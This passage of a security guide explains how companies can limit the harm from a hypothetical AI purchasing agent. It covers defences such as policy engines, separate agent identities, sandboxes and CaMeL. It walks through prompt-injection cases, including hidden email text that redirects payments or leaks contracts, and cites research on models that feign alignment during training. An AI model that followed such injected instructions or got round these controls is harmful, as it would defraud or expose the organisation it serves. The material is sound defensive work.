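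The same could happen with the purchasing agent. An update to the email system stops the injection filter from reading attachments, but nobody notices because no fraudulent payment goes out. Finance sees a year without fraud and raises the payment limit to avoid delays. The people who approve payments start checking them less carefully because they assume the filter has caught anything suspicious. Each change looks harmless to the people who make it because they believe the other two layers are working.

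Rasmussen's main remedy was to make the limits of safe operation visible. A wider safety margin may not last, because people adapt to it and use it up. The purchasing company could send its filter a harmless test message every week and tell finance whenever the filter misses one. It could also count the attacks that only the last layer stopped, since a rise in that number would show that earlier layers were weakening.

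Rasmussen drew much of this argument from accident investigations, which focus on cases where defences failed and so can't show how many accidents the same defences prevented. Reason himself credited engineered safety measures with making many dangerous technologies largely immune to single failures, and called this "an enormous engineering achievement".

### The debate over shared failures in AI

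In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine shared failures among methods for making AI models behave safely. They compare one method that fails 1% of the time with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they are safer than the single method, because all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if the ten always fail together, their combined failure rate is still 10%, and the single method is safer.

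Dung and Mai then compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are easy to add to current models. People can rate a model's answers so that training favours the ones they prefer, another AI model can provide the ratings, or a weaker supervisor can train a more capable model. According to Dung and Mai, five conditions threaten all three:

- a model's abilities grow very large or jump suddenly;
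- the model pretends during training to share its developers' aims;
- later training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour elsewhere;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- the model applies its safety training badly in new situations.

All three methods change the model itself, so for a company with an agent, a model trained with all three looks more like one layer than three.

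Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and they judged the overlaps by argument rather than measurement. Some of their judgements are unsettled. For example, they warn in the text that a method called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion between models, but mark it as safe from both in their summary table. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, so their results give little indication of how often a trained model and an outside control would fail together.

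Dung and Mai argue that developers should still use layers, because no single method is reliable enough, and should favour methods that fail under different conditions. One promising pair is debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and a technique that detects and changes patterns inside a model. In their analysis, only one of the seven conditions clearly threatens both, though nobody has shown that the two work well together.

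Microsoft argues for layers on similar grounds. It divides an agent's protection into the model, runtime safeguards such as content filters, the application's permissions and workflows, and the information given to users. Each layer is meant to cover failures that the others can't fully prevent. For example, a good filter can't make up for giving an agent unlimited powers. Microsoft, which sells security products, gives no measurements to support this argument. Qi and colleagues likewise assign different controls to different steps of an agent's work, such as input filters when it reads, checks against fixed constraints when it plans, and permission gates when it acts.

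Layers with a shared weakness can still be worth having. In the example at the start, three such layers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 10% to 5%. An extra layer does harm only if it interferes with another or leads people to relax. Kim et al. and Rasmussen describe these dangers.

A company that doesn't know how much its layers overlap can plan cautiously by assuming that together they stop no more attacks than the best layer would alone. The share that gets through can't be higher than this assumes, provided the layers don't weaken each other. If its best layer misses 10% of attacks, the purchasing company can assume that 10% get through and set the payment limit at a loss it could afford.

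## Deciding what the agent may do

A payment limit caps how much money the purchasing agent can lose, but the company also has to decide which actions the agent may take and what information it may use. The company should make these decisions before building or buying the agent, because they determine which tools to connect and which controls to pay for.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's guidance sets out a four-step risk assessment for deciding what an agent may do. The system's owner identifies the security risks, ranks them by their impact and the resources available, chooses and applies controls, and then decides whether to reduce the remaining risk further or accept it. The agency's addendum on agents adds autonomy levels and a way to follow untrusted data through the system. The addendum's measures are voluntary. The agency's web page still describes it as a release for public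 consultation, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the version announced on 17 June 2026 is final.

### Whether the job needs an agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping work of little value. If the purchasing company buys the same printer paper every month, a standing order will do the job without needing access to anyone's email.

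OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways to process invoices. An employee notices unusual details and can ask a colleague. Conventional software stops when an invoice doesn't fit its rules. An agent can interpret an invoice that fits no rule and adapt when information is missing, but it may continue where the employee or the software would have stopped.

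In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The agent has permission to pay that vendor that amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

The purchasing company could avoid some of this risk by using a model only for the part of the task that needs interpretation. The model could turn four differently worded offers into one table, and an employee could place the order.

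### What the agent can reach

If the company still wants an agent, it needs a list of everything the agent could do. The list should name actions rather than tools, because one tool may allow several actions with very different risks. For example, a connection to the supplier register might let the agent look up an address and change bank account details.

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing agents:

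- The *reachable surface* is all the data, systems, actions and outside destinations available to the agent.
- The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible once the controls are working.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else makes an independent decision.

The purchasing agent's reachable surface includes the mailbox, the contract files, the supplier register and the payment account. If the bank caps payments at €5,000 a day, the blast radius is €5,000 a day plus the harm from leaking anything in the mailbox or the contracts. If a person also has to approve every payment, the most serious thing the agent can do alone may be to leak a contract.

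A company has to limit what an agent can read as well as what it can send, because approving the last step doesn't protect information the agent has already read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a bad reply, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

The list also goes out of date. An update may allow a read-only connector to write, and OpenAI advises companies to block such new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

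### How predictable the agent is

Singapore's autonomy levels come from NVIDIA's article *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*. They measure how freely the model chooses which steps to take.

| Level | Who chooses the steps | Purchasing example | Controls NVIDIA suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody: one request gets one answer | A model summarises an offer that an employee pastes in | Ordinary software security |
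| 1 | The programmer fixes them all | Software sends each offer to a model, then sends the results to another model for comparison | Trace the data by hand and order the steps to keep untrusted data out of sensitive tools |
| 2 | The model chooses between fixed branches | A model sends each email down an "offer" or an "invoice" path | List every path, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval |
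| 3 | The model chooses freely and can revise its plan | The purchasing agent | Mark and clean untrusted data during the run, and consider human approval |

Designers can list every possible path at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, the model can repeat steps and revise its plan, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among five tools at each step could follow nearly ten million sequences in ten steps (5¹⁰).

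A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more risk. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to an agent's tools, and considers even a level 3 agent relatively safe if it has no sensitive tools and a person or program checks its output before use. A level 1 system that can make payments may also be fairly safe if no untrusted text can reach the payment step. The company should examine most closely the agents that combine a high level with sensitive tools, as its purchasing agent does.

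The level is partly the company's choice. If most purchases follow the same steps in the same order, the company could build a level 2 system for them and leave the unusual ones to an employee. It would lose some flexibility, but its engineers could examine every path before release.

### Following untrusted data through the agent

Taint tracing means marking every step that untrusted data has influenced. Once a run carries the mark, software either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. In the purchase of twenty laptops, it would work like this:

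1. The agent reads the employee's request and the list of approved suppliers. The run has no mark yet.
2. It reads four offers from the mailbox. Outsiders wrote them, so the run now carries the mark.
3. It compares the offers and picks one. The comparison inherits the mark.
4. It saves the supplier's delivery time and account number to memory, and both entries inherit the mark.
5. It produces a call to pay the deposit. Because of the mark, the software refuses the payment or asks a person.

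An honest offer and one with hidden instructions get the same mark, so marking doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. The mark must also stay with the memory entries, or a false account number saved in March would look trustworthy in May.

At level 3, text from any step can influence any later one, and NVIDIA calls tracing in the general case "almost intractable". Software can cautiously treat everything after the first email as untrusted. But the purchasing agent's job is to read offers, so the software would mark nearly every payment, and the mark would no longer distinguish risky payments from routine ones.

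The company could instead handle payment in a separate run that receives no emails. The purchasing run would pass on only an order number, and ordinary software would look up the amount in the order system and the account number in the supplier register. A manipulated agent could still choose the wrong order, but it couldn't introduce a new account number.

If a system can't be split up like this, NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when the agent retrieves it and, if possible, tracing it. As a last resort, it recommends human approval for every sensitive tool.

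### Combinations to avoid

Full tracing takes engineering work, but many people connect tools to an agent without writing code. A simpler test is to check only which capabilities the agent combines. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

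The outside channel may be hard to recognise. An agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or showing the user a link to click, because the web address can carry the stolen text. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, where programmers store code, that could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

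Willison listed 17 cases of this kind of data theft in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. The rule is attractive mainly because this fix works even if models get no better at resisting injection. But a vendor can't close a route that a customer opens by adding another company's tool, so Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta.

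Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says the agent should not work autonomously if a task needs all three. A person, or another reliable check, has to supervise it.

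Willison's rule is about stolen data, while Meta's also covers harmful changes. Suppose the purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails and can edit the supplier register, but lacks one part of the lethal trifecta because it can't send anything outside the company. An instruction hidden in an email could still make the agent replace a supplier's account number, and the next payment would go to the attacker. Meta's rule covers this case because editing the register counts as property C.

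The purchasing company could remove any one of the three properties:

- Without A, the agent would work only from employees' requests and a price list that the company has checked, so suppliers' text would never reach it.
- Without B, it could collect offers and write to suppliers but would see no budgets, contracts or payment systems.
- Without C, it could read offers and budgets and prepare an order, but a person would have to send it.

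An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way. Starting a new session also removes property A, but only if no untrusted text carries over in memory or files.

Both rules limit what a successful injection can do, however the attacker words it. They don't address other harms Meta lists, such as the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam and false information in answers. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a dangerous action without reading it. The version of the purchasing agent without B could still send suppliers false orders in the company's name, and the version without A could still split an order to avoid a manager's check. Neither rule protects against a thief who has copied the payment token.

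Some useful jobs don't fit the Rule of Two. Meta mentions background tasks in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them. A supervising agent that reads the same text could share the first agent's weakness.

### Rating each action

The rules about combinations identify dangerous agents but don't cover how to handle each action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. In the table below, likelihood is the chance that the agent takes the action wrongly, because of an attacker or its own mistake, before the company adds any limits. The ratings are judgements about one invented company, and another company could reasonably rate the same actions differently.

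| Action | Likelihood | Impact | Reversible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's catalogue | Low | Low | Yes | Allow |
| Email an approved supplier for a quote | Medium | Medium | No | Allow within limits |
| Order up to €5,000 of goods from an approved supplier | Medium | Medium | Usually, if someone cancels in time | Allow within limits |
| Pay an approved supplier's invoice | Medium | High | Rarely | Allow within limits |
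| Change a supplier's bank account in the register | Medium | High | Only until the next payment | Forbid |
| Pay a new supplier | High | High | Rarely | Ask a person |

Reading a catalogue does no harm by itself, though the catalogue may contain hidden instructions. The company can let the agent read it freely as long as later actions have their own limits and the software marks the run as untrusted.

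An email to a supplier could reveal the budget or another supplier's price. The agent should therefore fill in a fixed form with the product, quantity and delivery date, and send it only to addresses in the register. The limit on orders has to apply to each employee's daily total, or the agent could get around it by placing two orders of €4,500. OpenAI likewise advises companies to test combinations of actions as well as single ones.

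Payments to approved and new suppliers are both hard to reverse, but the company can check an approved supplier's invoice against its records. Software can confirm that the account is in the register, that the amount matches an order and that the goods have arrived. A daily cap then limits the worst loss to a sum the company can afford. The company has no earlier record of a new supplier, so a person decides whether to pay, because establishing that the firm exists and owns the account takes judgement.

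The company forbids changes to bank accounts because the agent doesn't need to make them. If a supplier moves to a new bank, a finance employee can phone the supplier on a number the company already has and update the register. Forbidding an action causes little disruption when the action is rare and someone else can do it.

Likelihood is the least reliable of the three ratings, because the agencies give no figures for it and an attacker can raise it by sending more emails. A company shouldn't allow an irreversible payment just because it considers fraud unlikely. It is safer to decide what the agent may do mainly on impact and reversibility, and to use likelihood when choosing which controls to build first.

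The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also propose having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. But agents that run on similar models may share a weakness, and checking an ordinary payment against the register is cheaper and more predictable. Software outside the model has to enforce whichever limits the company chooses.

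### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

Only the first action in the table clearly fits the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Their reason is that, until security practices and testing methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. A company that can't measure how often its agent will fail can at least choose work where a failure does little damage.

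The argument against this advice is that such work may not be worth automating with an agent. Meta argues that an email assistant must read incoming messages, search old ones and send replies to be of much use, and together those abilities give it all three properties in the Rule of Two. OpenAI adds that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards tools with less oversight. An employee who can't use the company's agent for purchasing might paste a confidential contract into a private account instead. Both companies develop AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in wider use, and neither gives figures on how often this happens.

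The rest of the agencies' guidance is less strict than that sentence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which would be unnecessary if agents never did high-risk work. They also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. The restriction makes more sense as a starting point, and as a limit on what an agent does alone, than as a permanent ban on higher-risk work.

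For the purchasing company, this would mean applying the advice to each action. From the start, the agent could read catalogues, request quotes and prepare payments for a person to approve. It could pay known suppliers within limits once the company had evidence that those limits worked. A company that can't enforce limits on individual actions should follow the advice as written.

The "non-sensitive" half of the advice is harder to relax because a person can approve a payment before it is made, but the agent has to read a document before using it, and nobody can undo a disclosure. The purchasing agent should therefore see only the budget for the current purchase, not the whole folder of contracts.

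### When a vendor runs the agent

A company that buys its agent as a service can rate the same actions, but it controls fewer of the safeguards. OpenAI divides the work roughly as follows, where the runtime is the software and machines the agent runs on.

| Matter | Company runs the agent | Vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the runtime | Company | Vendor |
| Separation from other customers' data | Company, within its own systems | Vendor |
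| Protection of stored credentials | Company | Vendor, for those it stores |
| Who may use the agent, and with which data | Company | Company |
| Which actions need approval | Company | Company |

Even when a company runs its own agent, another firm often supplies the model and processes the text sent to it. Mixed arrangements are also common. If a vendor's agent reaches the company's order system through a connector on the company's server, the company is responsible for that connector. According to OpenAI, which is itself a vendor, the organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, but the contract and the law may divide liability differently.

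A buyer can check some things in a trial account. It can see whether the settings allow single actions, such as reading the register without editing it, or only whole tools. It can email the agent a harmless hidden instruction and see what the agent does. It can also test stopping a task and cancelling the agent's access separately, to check that both controls work. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave a valid token with another service.

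The buyer depends on the vendor for evidence about the parts it can't see. OpenAI suggests asking outside vendors for their threat models (descriptions of how an attacker might succeed) and past security audits. The buyer should also ask which records of the agent's actions it will receive, and whether the vendor will tell it before changing the model or adding abilities to a tool. An audit report shows that someone examined the service at one time, which is weaker evidence than a test of this agent with the buyer's own suppliers.

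If the vendor can't show that a safeguard works, the buyer should rate the risk of the agent's actions as if the safeguard didn't exist. The buyer can still set a spending limit at its bank, deny the agent access to the contract folder and have its own staff make payments to new suppliers. If that leaves too much risk, it can buy a version of the agent that only prepares orders.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

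Some risk remains after all these choices, and a named person has to accept it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to define in their policies who owns risk. OpenAI recommends an inventory that lists each agent's accountable owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

The owner should be someone who would answer for the loss and can withdraw the agent's access. In the purchasing company, that is probably the finance director, not the engineer who built the agent or the manager who wants it launched this quarter. The director needs to see the risk in terms they can judge. If the bank allows €5,000 a day and finance checks payments against orders once a week, a fraud could cost up to €35,000 before anyone notices. The director can accept that possible loss, lower the limit, or pay for daily checks, which would reduce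 the maximum loss to about €5,000.

The record should state that figure and the harms that can't be measured in money, such as a leaked contract. It should also list the changes that cancel the acceptance. OpenAI calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. If the company connects a second bank account with the same limit, the possible loss doubles to €70,000 a week, and the director has to decide again.

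## Enforcing limits outside the model

The finance director's figure of €35,000 depends on the agent being unable to pay out more than €5,000 a day. Writing that limit only in the agent's prompt does not enforce it. Instructions injected through an email may still lead the agent to exceed it, so the director has accepted a risk of unknown size.

When a limit is set in ordinary software, a separate program checks each of the model's tool calls against a rule before the call runs. The program doesn't interpret the supplier's email, so instructions hidden there have no effect on it. An attacker who fully controlled the model's output could choose which calls the program receives, but the program would still block every call that breaks the rule.

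Telling the model about the limit is still useful, because the agent will then make fewer calls that the software has to refuse, and it can warn an employee early that an order needs a manager's approval. But the company should calculate its worst-case loss as if the instructions weren't there. Engineers can test whether the software enforces the limit by sending a €6,000 call directly to the payment tool, without using the model. If the payment goes through, the limit was only in the prompt.

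### A separate identity for each agent

Software can apply an agent's limits only if it can tell which agent is calling and for whom. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has no identity of its own. Under a tight deadline, its developers reuse a service account (an account for software rather than a person) with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors discover that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have to piece together what happened from chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs, and no named person is responsible for the agent.

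Giving the agent an employee's password causes similar trouble, because the records then show the employee doing whatever the agent did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. For the laptop purchase, this could work as follows:

1. The company registers the purchasing agent under its own name, with an owner and a list of the most it may ever do.
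2. An employee, Maria, signs in and asks for twenty laptops. The sign-in system records that she gave the agent this task, but the agent never receives her password.
3. The agent requests access to the mailbox. An authorisation server issues a token that names the agent, Maria, the permitted action (searching for offers) and the only system that should accept it. The token expires after ten minutes.
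4. The mail system checks the token on every search. The payment system would reject the same token.
5. The agent requests permission to place the €9,000 order. Maria may order only €5,000 of goods a day, so the server refuses until her manager has approved the purchase.

In the last step, the server grants only what both the agent and Maria are allowed to do. This protects against a confused deputy, because an employee can't use the agent to exceed their own authority. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a version of this in its own products, which pass information about the user to other services. Those services can then apply the user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials. Customers can also cap every agent's permissions, restrict access to certain hours, and grant extra access that ends automatically.

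### Short-lived credentials and fresh checks

Expiry time matters because many tokens work for anyone who has a copy. If theft is equally likely at any moment, a stolen key that the company replaces once a year works for another six months on average, and a stolen ten-minute token for another five minutes. NIST also warns that the simple keys many developers give to agents usually give access to a whole service rather than one function, and that people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs.

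A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a copied token even less useful. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the receiving system checks both the signature and the token, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The technique doesn't help if the thief controls the computer where the agent runs, because they can use the private key too.

Even a ten-minute token can become out of date, because Maria's manager might withdraw approval or finance might suspend the supplier after it is issued. For important actions, the receiving system should therefore check with the authorisation service again at each call. The support agent in the Five Eyes guidance lacked this check and relied on permissions it had confirmed only at start-up.

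The difficult part of least privilege is deciding what access the agent needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to apply it when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Issuing a token for each step partly solves this, because the company doesn't have to grant access to every system at the start. But someone still has to decide in advance which requests the server should accept, because a server that accepts every request provides no protection.

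Those decisions also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change but its authorisation stays the same. If the purchasing agent gains a tool for editing contracts, its old permission to open the contract folder becomes much more dangerous.

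### NIST's ten tenets

NIST brought these ideas together in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), a blog post of 27 October. It contains ten design principles for companies and for services used by consumers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require systems to

- treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for;
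- make the agent traceable to whoever launched it;
- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable;
- involve people when the stakes rise;
- separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try;
- record its actions in a log that it can't alter and that reveals tampering.

The principles depend on one another. For instance, Biometric Update explains that to stop a confused deputy, a company needs to combine delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision is always the same for the same request, rules and records. In the laptop example, a separate identity would show that the agent placed the order but wouldn't prevent it unless the server also checked Maria's authority.

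NIST says current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The basic requirements for identity and temporary access are the easiest to meet inside a company. NIST says companies can already use established standards to issue narrow, changeable tokens that only the intended system accepts. These standards include OAuth 2.0, which lets a user delegate access, and SPIFFE, which identifies software.

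Traceability becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a shipping agent to arrange delivery. The shipping agent should receive less authority than the purchasing agent, and its actions should still be traceable to Maria. Developers are working on a specification called Transaction Tokens to carry this information along the whole chain. When an agent acts for a consumer, identifying even a single agent is difficult, because a shop may be unable to tell it from a person if the customer has shared a password. NIST describes work on agent credentials tied to consumers' identities as at an early stage.

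The tenet on human involvement has the weakest support from standards. NIST acknowledges in its August post that standards may not exist for balancing usability and security when an agent asks people for approval. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his team starts this kind of project. The project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from the NCCoE, the NIST centre running it. A supplier can therefore claim that its product follows the tenets, but the tenets aren't yet detailed enough for a buyer to test the product against them.

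Proving who an agent represents does not prove that it may take a particular action. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a webinar held on 11 November 2026, where Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well existing infrastructure could support agents that use government services. She rated authentication of the approving person as strong, evidence of whom the agent acts for as partial, and proof that someone may represent a company as weak. Confirmation that a specific action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". A government service has to check this authority for agents run by strangers. The purchasing company has an easier task because it controls the agent, the order system and the supplier register, and can write the check itself.

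### A policy engine for payments

A policy engine is ordinary software that allows or refuses each tool call according to fixed rules. The purchasing company could write its rule for payments like this:

> The purchasing agent may pay an invoice only if it matches an open order with an approved supplier, the goods have arrived, the amount is no higher than the order, the account number is the one in the supplier register, and the day's payments total no more than €5,000. Every other payment must be refused.

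Suppose an approved supplier sends an invoice for €3,200 for monitors. The payment goes through in five steps:

1. The agent reads the invoice and produces a payment call containing the order number, the amount and the account number.
2. The policy engine receives the call before the bank does. It finds the order and confirms that the supplier is approved and the amount is correct.
3. The warehouse's records show that the monitors have arrived, and the account number matches the register.
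4. The agent has already paid out €1,100 that day. The new total would be €4,300, which is below the limit.
5. The engine sends the payment to the bank with its own credential and records the decision.

The next day, an email arrives with hidden text saying that the laptop deposit of €4,800 is due immediately, to a new account. The model follows the instruction and produces a payment call with the real order number for the laptops. The engine finds the order, but the laptops haven't arrived and the account number isn't in the register, so it refuses the call and returns the reasons to the agent. The hidden text may lead the model to try again with a smaller amount, but the engine will refuse that too, because the account number is still wrong.

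The rule also blocks some legitimate payments. The real laptop invoice, for €9,000, exceeds the daily limit, so someone in finance will have to pay it. A person will also have to handle any invoice from a new supplier.

The last sentence of the rule makes the engine refuse by default. Without it, the engine would block only the actions that somebody had thought to forbid. If an update let the payment tool schedule transfers, the agent could use the new function at once, whereas a default refusal would block it until someone wrote a rule allowing it. The company should apply the same principle to breakdowns, so that no payments go out while the engine can't reach the supplier register.

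A correct rule is no use if the agent can bypass it. For example, if the agent can run programs on a computer that stores the bank key in a settings file, it could use the key to send a payment directly to the bank without going through the engine. The engine, not the agent, should therefore hold the key.

A subtler failure can occur when two calls arrive at the same moment. If each is for €3,500, the engine may check both against the €1,100 already paid. Each would bring the total to €4,600, so the engine would allow both, and the company would pay out €8,100 in one day. To prevent this, the engine has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next. The bank's own limit is still useful because it catches mistakes in the engine.

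Engineers can test such a rule more thoroughly than they can test a model. They can test the engine with payments of €5,000 and €5,001, an old account number, an unknown order and two simultaneous calls, and expect the same results every time. These tests show that the software follows the rule, but someone who understands the company's purchasing still has to judge whether the rule is right.

### Sandboxes and network limits

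A policy engine is less effective when a single tool call can do many things. The purchasing agent might write a short program to compare prices in four suppliers' spreadsheets. The engine would see only a request to run a program, and couldn't easily predict everything the program would do. The company can let it run in a sandbox instead:

1. The agent's software creates a fresh sandbox and copies the four spreadsheets into it. It supplies no passwords and no other company files.
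2. The operating system blocks network access and limits how long the program can run.
3. The program writes its results to a table.
4. The software copies out the table and deletes everything else in the sandbox.

If one of the spreadsheets contained code that exploited a flaw in the program, that code could read three competitors' price lists but could not send them out directly. It could still put false prices in the table, so the agent's software should treat the table as untrusted.

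Many people instead run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate its user and access everything the user can. It suggests running these agents in a restricted environment, such as a tightly controlled container. A container isolates a program's files and processes from the rest of the computer, though it usually shares the computer's operating system. The restrictions can also reduce how often the agent must ask for permission.

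Some tasks need a network connection. A network allowlist lists the destinations an agent may contact and blocks all others. The purchasing agent might need only the mail server, the order system and the supplier register. The allowlist would then block an attempt to leak a contract through an image on an attacker's website.

An allowlist controls which servers the agent can connect to, but not what it does there. The mail server is on the list, but it can deliver a contract to anyone. A public file-sharing site would have the same problem, since an attacker can have an account there too. The policy engine therefore has to check the recipient of each email, even though the mail server is already allowed.

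The company can also divide the work among separate agents. One reads offers, another places orders and a third starts payments, each with its own identity, credentials and sandbox. An injection in an offer then reaches only an agent that can't pay anyone. The separation is weaker if the reading agent can send the others free text, because the message can carry the injection. A fixed form with a product code, quantity and supplier number leaves little room for injected instructions. The agents also shouldn't share a writable folder, or one could leave instructions there for another.

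Dividing the work can leave an agent without information it needs. If an invoice mentions a change in the delivery date, for example, the payment agent may not have the email that explains it. The company will need extra forms for such cases, or an employee to handle them. For occasional purchases, it might be cheaper to have a person make the payments.

### Approved tools and third-party servers

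Every limit so far depends on the company knowing what software its agent uses. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. To enforce the list, the company can give each approved component a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The agent's software recalculates the hash before loading a component and loads it only if the hash matches. When the vendor releases an update, the company tests it separately and then adds its hash to the list.

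This check detects changes made after approval, but it doesn't show that the approved version was safe. The company should therefore give each tool only the access it needs. A currency converter, however carefully examined, doesn't need access to the mailbox.

If the currency converter runs on another company's server, the purchasing company can't calculate a hash of the converter's code, but it can still check what the two systems exchange. Its software can save the tool's approved name, description and list of inputs, and block the tool if any of these change. It can also restrict each request to two currency codes and accept only a number close to the previous day's rate in reply. This would block hidden instructions in the reply but might let through a rate that was wrong by 2%, so the company might compare large conversions with a second source.

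Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It includes a function called elicitation, which asks the user for missing information during a task. NIST warns that elicitation could also be used to request the user's password. The protocol includes a warning against using the function for sensitive information, but the warning alone can't prevent this. The company can turn elicitation off for tools that don't need it, and keep passwords out of the agent's reach by having employees enter them only on the company's normal sign-in page.

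### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

These limits restrict which actions an agent can take, but the model that chooses among the permitted actions still reads suppliers' emails. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-model, or Dual LLM, pattern, which separates choosing actions from reading untrusted text. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but receives only trusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, so an email that manipulates it can't make it start a payment.

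Under this pattern, an attacker can still influence what the agent does, because the plan uses the quarantined model's answers. Suppose the plan is to find a supplier's address in an email and send a contract there. Hidden text in the email can't add a payment to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent would then follow the plan as written and send the contract to the attacker.

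Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, closes this gap by also tracking data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may read it, then checks those labels before every tool call. The labels are called capabilities. Suppose Maria asks the agent to find the cheapest of four laptop offers and email that supplier the draft contract:

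1. The privileged model sees Maria's request but none of the offers. It writes a short program that retrieves the offers, extracts the price and contact address from each, selects the lowest price and sends the contract.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It retrieves the four emails and passes them to the quarantined model.
3. Hidden text in the cheapest offer tells the model to pay a deposit and give a different contact address. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address.
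4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from a supplier's email. The contract has a label saying that only company staff and the contacts in the supplier register may read it.
5. The interpreter reaches the step that sends the contract. A policy compares the recipient with the contract's permitted readers, finds that the attacker isn't among them, and refuses.

The instruction to pay a deposit has no effect because the program has no payment step. The privileged model never receives the instruction, so the instruction can't cause it to add a payment step. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, which is its main advantage over a filter.

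CaMeL doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true. The hidden text could make the quarantined model report a price of €1 for each laptop, and the program would then select that supplier. If the supplier was approved and its address was in the register, the policy would allow the email. Separating the models wouldn't be enough to prevent this, but the company could also reject implausible prices or have an employee compare the offers before signing.

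CaMeL's original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary agent tasks with injection attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Those defences were removing tools that a task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

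CaMeL may lose more usefulness on some jobs than on the benchmark as a whole. It works best when the model can write the plan before reading the data. If Maria asked the agent to read a supplier's email and do whatever it required, the steps would depend on the email, so the privileged model couldn't plan them in advance. The company also has to write policies for its own tools that reject the attacker's address without blocking ordinary work.

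Later papers extend the design. *CaMeLoT* combines it with temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. For example, a company could require that goods arrive before any payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts CaMeL to systems with several agents, where an injection in one agent's data might otherwise influence another agent.

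There is little public evidence that widely used products have adopted CaMeL. None of the six open-source agents that Kim and colleagues examined tracked the origin of data as CaMeL does, though their survey left out commercial products. A company that wants this protection today will probably have to do some of the engineering itself. A separate payment run that receives only order numbers provides part of the protection with less work.

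### Harm that the limits cannot stop

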